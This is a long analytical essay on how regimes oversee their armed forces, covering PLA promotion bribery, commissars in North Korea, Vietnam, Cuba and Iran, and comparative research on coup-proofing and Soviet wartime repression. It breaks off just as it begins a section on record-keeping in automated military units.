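Suppose a colonel wants to command a brigade. He needs a good evaluation from the brigade's commissar, who hopes to become commissar of the group army. The commissar's promotion depends on officers above him, and if they expect gifts, the colonel is the obvious source of the money. The colonel will then want to recover what he paid from the majors below him. If the commissar reported the payments, he would be accusing the people who decide his next post, and he would have to explain how he got his current one.

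Colton's Soviet zampolit hid a shortage of trucks because he and his colonel both wanted the regiment to look good. The Chinese commissar in this example sells the judgement that the party appointed him to make, and he can do so without liking the colonel or sharing his views.

The charges against Zhang Youxia suggest that commanders, as well as political officers, sold promotions. Zhang was a commander, and Xinhua reports that he and Liu took bribes for helping others win promotion. The party has published no prices, buyers' names or dates, so outsiders cannot tell how common such sales were or whether commissars took a larger share.

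### Success, failure or a struggle at the top

The party presents the removals as proof that its controls work. After expelling Zhang and Liu, the leadership claimed that the army had become "purer, more consolidated". The Fifth Plenum declared that the party under Xi had removed serious dangers hidden in the military. Less than three weeks later, Zhang Shengmin called for tougher oversight, according to China Daily's *Senior official calls for tougher oversight to root out corruption* (2026).

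The number of removals alone can't show whether the controls worked, because nobody knows how many offenders there were. If inspectors remove 100 generals and 120 had taken bribes, they have done very well. If 1,000 had, they have caught one in ten, and how they chose those 100 matters a great deal.

The case that the controls failed is that offenders kept getting promoted. The system appointed five men to the Central Military Commission, the highest military body, in 2022 and expelled all of them within four years. Wang Houbin, who took over the Rocket Force in July 2023 after its previous commander had disappeared from view, was himself among the nine officers expelled in October 2025. RTP's *China revê critérios de promoção militar para reforçar lealdade política* reports that the Commission adopted rules in 2015 to strengthen supervision of officers and of the aides around military leaders,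 and that corruption in promotions continued despite them.

Others see a political struggle behind the charges. ANI's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* repeats comments from The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the party. Su Tzu-yun, a Taiwanese defence researcher, expects the removals to continue until the networks around the fallen officials are gone. The analyst Chen Pokong thinks that Xi is using corruption as a pretext and that his control over the army is weakening. The Business Today report, however, treats the same expulsions as a sign of tighter control.

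Zhang was Xi's ally, and the Jamestown Foundation reports that He Weidong is thought to have known Xi since the 1990s in Fujian province, where He Weidong served in a group army whose officers have done well under Xi. A simple purge of Xi's enemies therefore does not explain who was removed. Xi may have stopped trusting his own appointees, they may have begun to compete with one another, or he may have discovered that they were corrupt.

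These readings can be true together. If bribery was widespread, the evidence against a general could be genuine even if politics decided whom the inspectors investigated. The record best supports the view that vetting failed at promotion, because the party itself says it promoted the wrong men to its highest military posts. The record offers much weaker evidence of why the leadership moved against particular men when it did.

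Trial records with dates would help most in judging how well the controls worked. If Zhang Youxia took bribes, for example, the records could show whether he began in 2025, which would mean the inspectors were quick, or twenty years earlier, which would mean every commissar, committee and inspector who reviewed him had missed it or kept quiet. Records of how each case began would also help. A routine audit or a commissar's report would count in favour of the controls, and a confession from someone already under arrest would count for less. An instruction from Xi that came before any evidence would suggest a political motive.

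The pattern of cases offers a rougher test of whether the campaign targets corruption or patronage networks. If it targets corruption, the accused should cluster in posts with large budgets, whoever their patrons were. RTP reports that the campaign has fallen most heavily on the missile force, the regional commands and the departments that develop equipment, which partly fits that expectation. Zhang Shengmin also wants oversight to concentrate on equipment research and major construction projects. But when the plenum filled vacant seats on the Central Committee, it passed over Fu Wenhua, a former subordinate of Zhang Youxia. This looks like the removal of a network, though a party worried only about bribery would also be cautious about promoting him.

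The purge does harm even if every charge is true. *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (CNA, August 2026) reported that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior posts. An acting commander has good reason to avoid decisions that might count against him.

On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued new measures on choosing officers. According to Xinhua, they cover assessment, promotion, rotation and supervision, and favour officers who are loyal and the same inside as out. The full text is not public. According to RTP, PLA Daily admitted that week that political loyalty remained "difficult" to assess, especially in "two-faced" officers who hide their motives, and blamed vague criteria, infrequent checks and limited tools. It said assessors should look at an officer's conduct over time, on duty and off, in public and in private, and compare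 that conduct with audit and inspection results.

By this standard Xu Qinxian was an easy case, since he told his superiors directly that he would not go. A general who takes bribes but has a perfect record of political study is much harder to detect. A PLA Daily commentary of 4 December also called for digital and intelligent tools in personnel work, but the passages published in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao do not explain what data those tools would use or who would check their results.

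## Political officers in North Korea, Vietnam, Cuba and Iran

In June 2026, North Korea's ruling party removed Pak Hui Chol on charges similar to the promotion bribery for which China expelled Zhang Youxia three months later. Pak had managed personnel and party discipline in the army's political bureau, so his job, like Miao Hua's in China, was to judge other officers. The communist parties of Vietnam and Cuba also have organisations inside their countries' armies. Iran has no ruling party, but its Supreme Leader, the cleric who commands the armed forces, sends his own representatives to serve beside his commanders. The four states differ most in how much power the overseer has over a commander's orders and in who supervises the overseer.

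| | Who appoints the overseer | Can he block an order? | To whom he reports | Who watches him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | The army's political bureau; the party's organisation department decides senior posts | Yes | The political officer above him, and through him the party | The party's organisation department |
| Vietnam (local commands) | The local party secretary holds the post automatically | Probably only through the party committee | The local party committee | Higher party committees |
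| Cuba | The army's own party organisations | No known veto | Party leaders, several of them generals | The top leadership |
| Iran | The Supreme Leader | No known veto, but he monitors operations | The Supreme Leader | The Supreme Leader's office |

The entries for Vietnam and Cuba are partly inferences from how their party bodies work.

### North Korea's two overseers

Every commander in the Korean People's Army has two overseers, as Hutchinson (2022) explains in *Army of the Indoctrinated*. One is a political officer from the General Political Bureau, which runs indoctrination and party life. The other is a security officer from the Military Security Command, which investigates crimes, hunts for spies and dissidents, and tracks unit movements. The three officers report through separate chains that all end at the Organization and Guidance Department, the party office that controls careers.

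The commander has to make sure that his report agrees with the other two. Suppose a regiment's fuel store is 20 tonnes short. If each of the three men independently has a one in two chance of missing the theft, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But if they agree on a figure before writing, the party learns no more from three reports than from one.

Hutchinson writes that an order takes effect only when the political officer has co-signed it. *Analysis of Organizational System of NK People's Army* (2022), by the former North Korean diplomat Kim Dong Su, describes a narrower power to reject and stop orders that go against the party's line. If Hutchinson is right, a commissar who is asleep or afraid to commit himself holds up every order, whereas on Kim's account an order goes ahead unless the commissar objects. Either power is greater than that of a Chinese commissar, whose committee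 can outvote him. Kim adds that the political bureau can punish or replace commanders it considers disloyal or incapable.

The Military Security Command's main task is to prevent a coup, according to North Korea Leadership Watch (2022), a website that follows the country's elite. Tracking units helps with this, because plotters have to move troops at some point. The command's agents can also follow officers and listen to their conversations, but Kim Dong Su says they may not do this to political officers or party chiefs.

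The command's independence from the political bureau is also uncertain. South Korea's *2020 Defence White Paper* places both directly under the Supreme Commander, Kim Jong Un. Hutchinson writes that the party controls the command through the bureau, although Kim also gives the command direct orders. If Hutchinson is right, the command would need Kim's personal backing to investigate the bureau.

### What the North Korean dismissals show

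Pak Hui Chol held his post from 2022 to 2026. According to RIA Novosti (2026), North Korean state media accused him of extorting bribes from men who wanted promotion, taking state funds, materials and housing, and moving his associates into important posts. The Supreme Court sentenced him and his accomplices in July, but the official report did not give the penalties. Kim Jong Un complained that the man responsible for exposing corruption had become its ringleader. In *Changes in the KPA High Command*, Madden (2026) thinks Pak's network created a "shadow hierarchy" without directly challenging Kim's power.

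Pak was only a major general, but he ran party organisation and anti-corruption work for the whole army. According to China News Weekly (2026), the party's Organization and Guidance Department traditionally fills his post with its own appointee rather than promoting a political officer from inside the army. When Pak fell, the department's head, Kim Jae Ryong, lost his posts at the same party meeting, while the director of the political bureau kept his. The party evidently blamed the people who had chosen Pak.

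The case fits Kim Dong Su's claim that security agents could not watch political officers. But nobody has published how the investigation began, so it could have started with a security report, a rival, or an officer who had paid for a post and not received it.

The political bureau has also changed directors often, with at least seven men holding the post between 2012 and 2026. Hwang Pyong So, once Kim Jong Un's most frequent companion on inspections, disappeared from public view after the first audit of the bureau in more than 20 years. North Korea Leadership Watch dates this to 2018. It probably happened in 2017, because Shephard Media's *North Korea 'military reshuffle' raises eyebrows in Seoul* (2018) reports that by May 2018 Kim Su Gil had already replaced a different director, Kim Jong Gak.

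Kim Su Gil had done a similar job before. After executing his uncle Jang Song Taek in 2013, Kim Jong Un sent Kim Su Gil to take over the Pyongyang party committee, which Jang's associates had run. 38 North's *Personnel Adjustments at KPA General Political Bureau* describes him as someone Kim Jong Un uses to lead tainted institutions.

These dismissals are good evidence that no director has been strong enough to resist the leader. *Songun Politics and the Political Weakness of the Military in North Korea* argues that the country's political institutions were designed to prevent such resistance, and that the army has little political weight despite its large role in protecting the regime. The dismissals are much weaker evidence that the bureau does its work honestly. An audit every 20 years leaves plenty of time to sell posts, and replacing the director does not remove his subordinates. Pak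 stayed in office under at least two directors, in a position that 38 North had called arguably the most powerful in the bureau after the director's.

Kim Jong Un's remedy was more "education and control", as Gökce (2026) reports in *'Intensify' education, control to prevent corruption in army, North Korean leader says*. On 29 August he also reshuffled the overseers. Xinhua's *DPRK ruling party convenes key military meeting* (2026) lists the main changes:

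- Kim Song Gi, the director of the political bureau, became defence minister.
- Yu Kwang U moved from the head of military security to first vice-director of the political bureau.
- Om Ju Ho, the air force's political commissar, took over military security.

According to Madden, Kim Song Gi appears to have kept his old post as well. If he has, the same man heads both the ministry and the bureau that supervises it. The Soviet party feared in 1957 that a minister might take over the political officers, but in North Korea the chief political officer became the minister. When one man controls both, a complaint about the ministry has to reach someone above him.

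Madden notes that senior men have moved between the political bureau and military security before. Yu may now be better at finding someone like Pak, since he knows how investigators work. But a security chief who expects to move to the political bureau next has a reason not to investigate its officers.

### Vietnam, with and without commissars

In March 1935, before Vietnam's communists had an army, their party congress decided that each guard unit should have a party representative beside the commander and his deputy to monitor political work, according to the *National Defence Journal*, the Vietnamese army's theoretical magazine.

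By the usual account, Vietnam's army moved to single command in the 1980s, and a party resolution restored commissars in about 2005. The terms of both changes still need to be checked against the resolutions. If that account is right, Vietnam has had about 20 years under each arrangement with the same party in charge throughout, which allows a comparison that the Red Army's history does not.

Even so, the comparison would reveal little about coups. If the single-commander system had carried a 5 per cent risk of a coup attempt every year, the chance of 20 years without one would still be about 36 per cent (0.95^20). Two decades without an attempt would therefore not show that the system was safe. Combat performance is just as hard to compare, because Vietnam was fighting in Cambodia for most of the 1980s and has not fought a major war since 2005. Records of discipline, desertion and bribery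 in the same divisions before and after the change would be more useful.

Officers also had reasons to be loyal that did not depend on commissars. ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, reported in 2021 that two generals had joined the Politburo and that the army held 23 Central Committee seats, more than any other bloc. Generals with that much influence in the party had little to gain by overthrowing it.

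The most recent changes concern local forces. Phạm (2026), in *The number of Deputy Commanders of the Military Command*, reports that under a new government resolution the party secretary of each commune, the lowest level of local government, also serves as political commissar of its military command. Because his career is in the local party, he has less reason to protect the commander than a zampolit, who lives beside his commander. He probably also knows less about the work and has less time for it.

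The commune's military party branch has two superiors. According to Vương's *New regulations of the Politburo on party organization*, the commune's party committee leads the branch in every respect, but the branch must also follow the higher military party committee's resolutions on military tasks. If a commune wants its militia for flood repairs on the day of a provincial exercise, the secretary has to persuade one committee to give way. In mid-2026, Wikiwand's *People's Army of Vietnam*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, listed General Nguyễn Trọng Nghĩa as head of the army's General Department of Political Affairs.

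### Cuba, where the army came before the party

The Bolsheviks already had a party when they hired officers they did not trust. In Cuba, Fidel Castro's guerrillas took power in 1959, six years before the Communist Party took its present form in 1965. The new Revolutionary Armed Forces had replaced the old army, so they did not need to supervise its colonels. Fonseca's *Cuban Military Culture* describes how this break gave them an identity based on ideological purity and contempt for "mercenary" professionalism. A commissar sent to watch a guerrilla commander would probably have done less for the revolution than the commander whose loyalty he was questioning.

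*From Fidelismo to Raulismo* classes the years from 1959 to 1979 in Cuba as a period of subjective control in Huntington's sense, because officers identified with the leaders' goals. Party organisations were still useful, however. By the late 1960s soldiers were running much of the economy, and Cuba's failure to produce its target of ten million tons of sugar in 1970 showed how weak its civilian institutions were. The leadership then strengthened the party and returned the army to defence. The essay also argues that modernisation during the 1970s gave the army a dangerous degree of autonomy, which led the leaders to adjust their controls again.

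In Cuba, it is hard to tell whether the party controlled the army or the reverse. World Politics Review's *The Party and the Army* reports that four of the 13 members of the party's Political Bureau were active-duty generals under Raúl Castro, who had run the armed forces before succeeding his brother. The article cautions against calling this a military takeover, since Cuba never clearly separated civilian and military roles. Fonseca calls the arrangement "institutional fusion" and expects any change of leader to go through the army.

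The most serious known case of discipline against a senior Cuban officer began in June 1989 with the arrest of General Arnaldo Ochoa, who had commanded Cuban troops in Africa. Fandom's *Revolutionary Armed Forces*, a history written by enthusiasts, describes a clean-up of the army and the Interior Ministry in which Ochoa and Colonel Antonio de la Guardia, a ministry officer, were convicted. The main charge was drug trafficking, and a firing squad shot both men and two others in July. Some observers believed the charges, while others thought the Castros were removing a popular general.

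The army did not resist the execution of Ochoa, a Hero of the Republic. That is strong evidence of the Castros' personal authority, but it does not show that the party organisations worked. Either Ochoa was innocent and they failed to protect him, or he was guilty and neither they nor the security officers, some of whom were his co-defendants, stopped him in time.

Castro then put an army general, Abelardo Colomé Ibarra, in charge of the Interior Ministry. The Soviet leaders who arrested Beria had relied on the army being separate from the security police. Castro brought the two closer together in Cuba, which was safe as long as his brother Raúl commanded the army. *Cuba Military Culture*, from FIU's Gordon Institute, finds that the ministry still handles everyday repression, which lets the army keep its image as the people's institution.

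### Iran's clerics and counterintelligence bodies

Iran has two main military forces, the regular army and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which was founded to protect the revolution. According to the Government of Canada's *The evolving role and limitations of Iran's security apparatus*, the Supreme Leader's representatives serve at every level and are responsible for political oversight and indoctrination. They also run *gozinesh*, a compulsory ideological review of public servants. IranWire's *The Revolutionary Guards* describes the representative's job in the Guards as monitoring all operations and activities. A separate military office, whose head the Leader also appoints, handles appointments and dismissals in the Guards.

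The Leader often filled these posts with people he knew well. The Washington Institute describes two brothers with close ties to Ali Khamenei, the Supreme Leader until 2026. One held a senior military post for more than 25 years, and the other was Khamenei's representative to the Qods Force, the Guards' foreign operations branch. Personal trust makes an overseer more reliable for the man who appointed him, but it doesn't automatically pass to a successor.

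American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. When some officials whom his father had directly appointed asked about their positions, the new Leader decreed that none of them needed a new appointment for the time being, according to HotNews.ro's *Prima numire făcută de noul lider suprem al Iranului*. A Soviet zampolit's authority came from the party, so he did not have to ask whether he still held his post when Stalin died.

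Other bodies are responsible for catching spies. The regular army and the Guards each have their own counterintelligence organisation, which Grey Dynamics' *Iranian Intelligence Community* says also watches the force's own members. According to the Iran Primer's *Iran's Intelligence Agencies*, an office reporting to the Supreme Leader nominally coordinates these organisations, and the Guards' intelligence organisation has a long rivalry with the civilian intelligence ministry.

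### What screening for belief missed

On 13 June 2025 Israel killed several of Iran's most senior commanders within hours, including the armed forces' chief of staff and the head of the Guards. Israeli officials said their agents had smuggled drones into Iran beforehand and launched some of them from there. These claims need some caution because Israel had an interest in making Iranian officers suspect one another. The strikes show that Iran had failed to protect its most important secrets, but they do not prove that ideologically vetted officers were working for Israel, since satellites and intercepted phone calls can also reveal where a general sleeps.

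An ideological review examines an officer's religious practice and political opinions, so a spy whom a foreign service is paying or blackmailing may answer every question correctly. Suppose that 1,000 officers know where the commanders live and five of them are spies. If 95 per cent of the loyal officers and 90 per cent of the spies pass the review, about 950 officers remain. The proportion of spies falls only from 5 to about 4.7 per 1,000, and the army loses around 50 loyal officers. The review may even do harm if commanders stop worrying about anyone who has passed it.

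Iran had a warning about Israeli infiltration in 2022, when Hossein Taeb was dismissed after 13 years as head of the Guards' intelligence organisation. JNS's *Mojtaba Khamenei appoints 6 new chiefs to Iran's war-ravaged command* reports a general view that he lost the job partly for failing to stop it. Replacing him did not solve the problem. The strikes of June 2025 followed three years later, and eight months after that Israel and the United States killed the Supreme Leader and more senior commanders.

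One possible reason is that each force investigates its own people. A general whose staff has leaked a secret would rather deal with it quietly than let a rival service find out, and the office that is supposed to coordinate the investigators has little real power over them. Iran had many overseers by June 2025, but some were checking beliefs when they should have been looking for spies, and those looking for spies were divided among rival services.

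Belief may have helped in other ways. After the attack of 28 February, Iran sent waves of missiles and drones against Israel and American bases (Yang, 2026, *Iran's supreme leader appoints 6 new military commanders*). Its forces kept fighting until a ceasefire on 8 April, without the man who had commanded them for decades. Belief could explain this, but so could orders prepared in advance or fear of what defeat would bring.

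On 10 August 2026 Mojtaba Khamenei appointed six commanders. They filled gaps left by the war, according to Sharifi in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*. One of them, Taeb, now heads the Basij, the Guards' volunteer force for internal security. He may have been chosen because he had led it before, but his record in counterintelligence evidently did not disqualify him.

The new Leader had not appeared in public by then, and many believed the February strike had wounded him. Gulf News' *Mojtaba Khamenei's latest power move* reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian called him completely healthy after a meeting of nearly seven hours. Officers outside that small circle know their commander-in-chief through written decrees and an account on X that bears his name. There is no sign that anyone has forged an order, but a forgery would be as hard for them to detect as it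 was for German officers on 20 July 1944.

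## What comparative studies find about coups and combat

Iran's forces fought on in 2026 after losing their Supreme Leader, and the Chinese army cleared Beijing in 1989 although one of its best generals had refused to take part. Single cases like these can't show how often overseers affect the outcome, so political scientists have compared dozens of countries, or thousands of units in one army. They have mostly studied other controls, such as rival armed forces, purges and secret police, and their results may not fully apply to commissars.

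### Three measures of success

A ruler can judge his controls over the army by whether it attempts fewer coups, obeys him in a crisis, and fights well.

A control's measured effect on coups can depend on whether a study counts attempts or successes. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* notes that nearly half of all attempts succeed. A control that made every attempt fail would help the ruler greatly without changing the number of attempts.

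Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* points out that armies can be disloyal either by overthrowing the ruler or by declining to defend him against a popular uprising or a rebellion. A study that counts only coups would treat an army as loyal even if it stayed in its barracks while a crowd stormed the palace, so obedience in a crisis needs a separate measure. Most of the Soviet army neither led nor resisted the August 1991 coup attempt.

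Researchers measure performance in battle by territory gained, soldiers lost, losses inflicted on the enemy, desertions and wars won. These measures can conflict. For example, a division that holds its ground because police shoot anyone who runs will have few deserters but perhaps many dead.

### Why the coup record of communist states proves so little

Perlmutter and LeoGrande observed that no army had overthrown a ruling communist party by 1982, and luck is an unlikely explanation. If sixteen communist states had each lasted 20 years, with a 2 per cent chance of a successful coup every year, the chance of no coup would be about one in 640.

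Something protected these parties from coups, but political officers were only one of their controls. They also purged their armies, kept security troops separate from them, reserved the best careers for party members, and enrolled most soldiers in the party or its youth league. If every communist state used most of these controls, a comparison with other dictatorships measures their combined effect. The Soviet Union had no successful military coup either when commissars countersigned orders or when they did not, so the countersignature was not essential there.

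Research on foreign patrons has the same difficulty. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020) covers all dictatorships that had a great-power sponsor between 1946 and 2010. American, French and British sponsorship was not associated with regime survival, while Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse. According to a summary from Hachette Speakers Bureau, Adam Casey's book *Up in Arms* studied 280 Cold War autocracies and found American-backed regimes far less stable than Soviet-backed ones.

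Soviet help could have included political officers, but also weapons, money and advice on running a secret police. Moscow may also have preferred clients that already had a disciplined party. A regime can collapse through revolution or invasion as well as a coup, so these results are only indirect evidence about the army.

### Rival forces and failed coups

The best-studied way to prevent a coup is to build other armed forces that can fight the regular army. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, examined how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their rulers. He found five common practices:

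- giving the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of the same religious group
- building a second army that does not answer to the defence ministry
- running several security agencies that watch the army and one another
- improving the regular officers' technical skills
- finding the money for all this

Political officers are not on the list. Officer training can help prevent coups because a skilled officer knows how much force he would need to defeat the ruler's second army. He therefore has to recruit more units, which means more conversations and more chances for somebody to report him.

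Arab states had 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power and still held it when Quinlivan wrote.

A ruler who relies on a single protector can be overthrown by him. Nazim Kzar, Iraq's only security chief, nearly overthrew the government in June 1973, and the regime then created several competing agencies. In Syria, Asad fell ill in late 1983 and came to suspect that his brother Rifaat, whose four elite brigades in Damascus formed a second army, meant to succeed him. Asad brought other loyal units into the capital, and the two sides faced each other for about a month until the brothers met and Rifaat backed down.

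Because Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, his cases show how the practices could work, but not how many rulers used them and fell anyway.

In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) tested the idea more widely, using data on security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies. She found that rival forces make a coup attempt less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist it and much less by stopping the plotters from coordinating. Her later book extends the work to 110 countries over fifty years. In an interview in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she said that rival forces do not deter attempts and can provoke them by making regular soldiers resentful. They also raise the risk that a coup will turn into civil war.

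Powell (2017), however, cites several studies, including his own, as showing that such measures reduce the likelihood of coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* offers a less encouraging explanation for the decline in coups in the Middle East and North Africa. Using data for 1950 to 2013, it argues that sophisticated controls end runs of repeated coups and give rulers more time, but that a ruler who lasts for decades still faces a high risk of eventually falling to one. Coups can therefore become less frequent even if officers are just as willing to attempt them.

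The best measure against a coup may also depend on who is plotting. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) distinguish coups by elite officers from those by lower-ranking combat officers in the same region, and argue that the two groups have different motives, opportunities and means. A regiment's political officer might notice a colonel recruiting captains but would probably miss a plot among generals like the one against Beria.

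De Bruin did not test countersignature, which lets a commissar obstruct an order by refusing to sign it. But if coups fail mainly because armed men resist them, that refusal is a weak defence unless some troops side with the commissar.

### What coup prevention costs in battle

Quinlivan found that second armies often fight well unit by unit, because they have better weapons, longer training and more confidence, but that rulers can hurt military performance by how they use them. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet T-62 tanks. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave most of its tanks to trusted formations, which it held back from the first assault. It therefore used older tanks in its surprise attack, when conditions were the best of the war, and sent in the new ones later in a series of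 desperate attempts to break through.

Secrecy is another drawback, because an army will struggle to support the troops fighting a war if its head learns of the war only after it starts. Iraq's chief of staff said that the Republican Guard, the regime's second army, had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

Fear of a coup weakens some dictators' armies more than others. Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* compares North with South Vietnam between 1963 and 1975, and Iran with Iraq between 1980 and 1988. She argues that regimes under serious threat of a coup adopt practices that waste their military power. Regimes without that threat, and with ambitious aims abroad, tend to adopt the effective practices people associate with democracies. The practices can change over time or differ between units of one army.

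Iraq's war with Iran is the most useful case because the ruler stayed the same. According to *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Saddam Hussein changed his policies on promotion, training, command and information when his view of the threats around him changed, and his army improved. It became ineffective again after the war, as its defeats in 1991 and 2003 showed.

Quinlivan describes part of the change in Iraq's army during the Iran-Iraq War. In March 1987 Saddam met his commanders to discuss the possibility of losing. The Republican Guard, which had started the war as a single brigade, then grew to twenty-eight and took in competent officers and college students from many communities. At the same meeting, Saddam and his commanders also decided to use more poison gas and attack more oil tankers. Better command may explain part of Iraq's success in the last year of the war, but gas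 and extra troops also helped.

By the usual account, North Vietnam's army kept political commissars until the 1980s, so it still had them when it won its long war against South Vietnam. This does not show that the commissars helped, but it counts against the claim that a second authority in every unit must ruin an army.

### How repression changed Soviet soldiers' conduct

*Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov 2022) examines how Stalin's terror affected the men who later fought for him. It links the wartime records of 11.6 million soldiers born in Soviet Russia to about 2 million pre-war political arrests by counting the arrests within 10 kilometres of each soldier's birthplace. The count covers repression of civilians and contains no information about commissars.

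They then sorted what happened to the soldiers into three groups:

| Recorded outcome | What the researchers took it to mean |
|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | The soldier obeyed orders despite the danger |
| Missing, captured, deserted, defected or punished for misconduct | The soldier avoided fighting |
| Decorated for individual bravery | The soldier did more than his orders required |

Their explanation uses a small model. A soldier would freely choose to make an effort *w*, and his commander orders an effort *o*. Repression of amount *r* alienates him, which lowers the effort he wants to make to *w* − *αr*. It also makes him expect punishment if he falls short of the order. He chooses the effort *a* that makes this total as small as possible:

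(*a* − (*w* − *αr*))² + *δr*(*o* − *a*)²

The second term applies only when *a* is below *o*. The number *α* measures how strongly repression alienates the soldier, and *δ* how much he fears punishment. Repression raises the effort of the least willing soldiers and lowers that of the most willing. If *o* = 10 and *r*, *α* and *δ* all equal 1, a reluctant soldier's effort rises from 2 to 5.5, while a keen soldier's falls from 14 to 13. The keen soldier already exceeds the order, so he has no punishment to fear, and repression only alienates him.

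The records fit this prediction. Soldiers from places with more arrests were more likely to die or be wounded and less likely to desert, surrender or go missing, but they won fewer medals for bravery. Rozenas and colleagues reported the same pattern in the version published in 2024.

Places with many arrests may have differed from those with few in ways that also affected soldiers. The researchers therefore compared men born in the same square of 25 by 25 kilometres, and men born on either side of regional borders where the police on one side had been more zealous. The remaining weaknesses are mostly in the records. Commanders often listed prisoners as missing, and the army drafted only 53 per cent of the men within 100 kilometres of their birthplace, so some may never have seen the arrests there. Officers may also have denied medals to men from suspect districts or given them more dangerous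 work. The researchers could not rule this out, but they found no sign that such men missed promotions or faced more enemy fire, and the pattern held among soldiers in the same unit.

### Secret police inside the divisions

Lyall and Zhukov (2025), in *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, studied the secret police who oversaw the Soviet army from within. They traced 25,079 officers from the special departments and SMERSH and counted how many served in each of 1,048 divisions in each month of the war. They excluded political officers. The average division had ten secret-police officers, who also commanded the companies that caught men fleeing to the rear.

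The study compared each division with itself at other times and controlled for the battle and the month. When the number of police officers doubled, the share of a division's losses listed as missing fell by 1.4 percentage points and the share killed rose by 0.52 points. In an average division, that meant about two fewer men missing and three more killed each month. The share of soldiers who won medals for bravery fell by 0.34 points.

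They also compared two similar divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in September and October 1941. The 168th had 57 police officers and the 90th had one. The 168th counter-attacked repeatedly, sometimes without the artillery fire its officers thought necessary. The 90th retreated in disorder and recorded only one counter-attack in six weeks. In October, prisoners made up 3.7 per cent of the 168th's recorded losses and 20.2 per cent of the 90th's, but the dead made up 33.9 per cent of the 168th's and 18.9 per cent of the 90th's.

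Both divisions had commissars under the decree of July 1941. On 10 October the 90th's commissar and commander signed a report that only 600 men were fit for duty. So a commissar could not keep a division together by himself, although nobody can say whether the 90th would have collapsed sooner without one.

Armies elsewhere have used similar methods. An earlier draft of Lyall and Zhukov (2023) cites an estimate that nearly a third of armies in conventional wars since 1800 fielded troops to stop their own men retreating. The published study covers 526 land battles between 1939 and 2011. Armies with such troops had fewer men missing but more killed and wounded, and they suffered higher losses relative to the enemy's.

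About 28 per cent of the countries that used blocking troops won their wars, against 37 per cent of those that did not. After adjusting for other differences, Lyall and Zhukov estimated that blocking troops lowered the probability of victory by 50 percentage points. This estimate calls for caution because the unadjusted gap is only about 9 points. They also say that the estimate is not causal, because armies that are already losing may turn to blocking troops as a last resort.

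### The selection problem

Rulers often appoint overseers when they already fear the army, and countries may turn to blocking troops because they are already losing. A useful control can therefore look harmful.

Suppose that ten rulers have armies with a 10 per cent risk of a coup attempt each year, and ten others have armies with a 2 per cent risk. The first ten, worried about coups, appoint overseers, who halve the risk to 5 per cent. A researcher who compared this with the other group's 2 per cent would wrongly conclude that overseers more than double the risk.

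Comparisons can also overstate how well purges prevent coups. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga studied military purges under 438 dictators between 1969 and 2003 and linked them to opportunities for a dictator to consolidate his power. If rulers purge when they are strong enough to get away with it, the absence of coups afterward may come from their strength rather than from the purge.

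Missing evidence makes this worse. Two colonels who discuss a coup and then give up leave no record, whether they stopped because a commissar was watching or because they lost their nerve. The files may show only an arrest both for a plot that the police stopped early and for one they invented, such as the one they attributed to Tukhachevsky. Counts of coup attempts therefore mostly include plots that got far enough for outsiders to notice.

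Comparing the same army at different times avoids only some of these errors. Stalin restored commissars in 1937 and 1941, when he had new reasons to worry, so a study of the Red Army over time would have to separate the effects of the commissars from those of the emergency.

Comparisons of units within one army are more reliable if researchers know how the ruler assigned the overseers. Lyall and Zhukov found that the secret police sent more officers to infantry units and to units with more minorities, peasants and older men, where it expected more desertion. That should make desertion look more common in heavily policed divisions, yet it was less common there, so the evidence that police presence reduced desertion is fairly strong. The finding about deaths is weaker, because infantry units near the enemy lose more men regardless of who oversees them. Comparing each division with itself over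 time removes lasting differences like this one but not sudden changes, such as a transfer to a worse part of the front.

### What this leaves for political officers

| Study | Control it examined | Does it isolate political officers? |
|---|---|---|
| Quinlivan | Second armies, security agencies and loyal kin | No, they are not among his five practices |
| De Bruin | Armed forces that balance the army | No |
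| Talmadge | How dictators promote, train and command their officers | No, though one of her armies had commissars |
| Rozenas and colleagues | Arrests of civilians before the war | No |
| Lyall and Zhukov | Secret police and blocking troops | It excludes them |

Two findings hold up reasonably well. The first is De Bruin's finding that rival armed forces make coups more likely to fail, which both the cross-national data and the case studies support. The second is that fear keeps soldiers in line but makes them show less initiative. The two Soviet studies that found this share an author and many of the same records, so they are not fully independent, but battles outside the Soviet Union show the same pattern of fewer missing men and more deaths. The data on those battles do not cover medals, so the evidence on initiative comes from the Red Army alone.

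Neither finding necessarily applies to commissars, who have no second army and do much of their work by persuasion rather than punishment. If soldiers saw a commissar as another policeman, he probably affected them much as the special departments did. If they trusted him, he may have made them more willing to fight, the opposite of repression's effect in the model.

Researchers could test this with the Soviet personnel files. Every regiment was supposed to have a commissar in the autumn of 1941, but commissars died in action and replacements took time to arrive. Researchers could compare regiments just before and after they lost a commissar with similar regiments that kept theirs, to see whether desertions rose or initiative improved while the post was empty. They would have to allow for the effects of the fighting itself, since a regiment that had just lost its commissar had usually lost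 many other men.

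## What automated forces record and who checks it

Lyall and Zhukov could count the secret police in each Soviet division because clerks had kept a file on every officer. An automated unit can produce a much fuller record without clerks, since the software that finds a target can also store the camera footage and how long the operator took to approve the target. But somebody has to require the record, protect it and let an outsider read it.

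### One strike, four kinds of control

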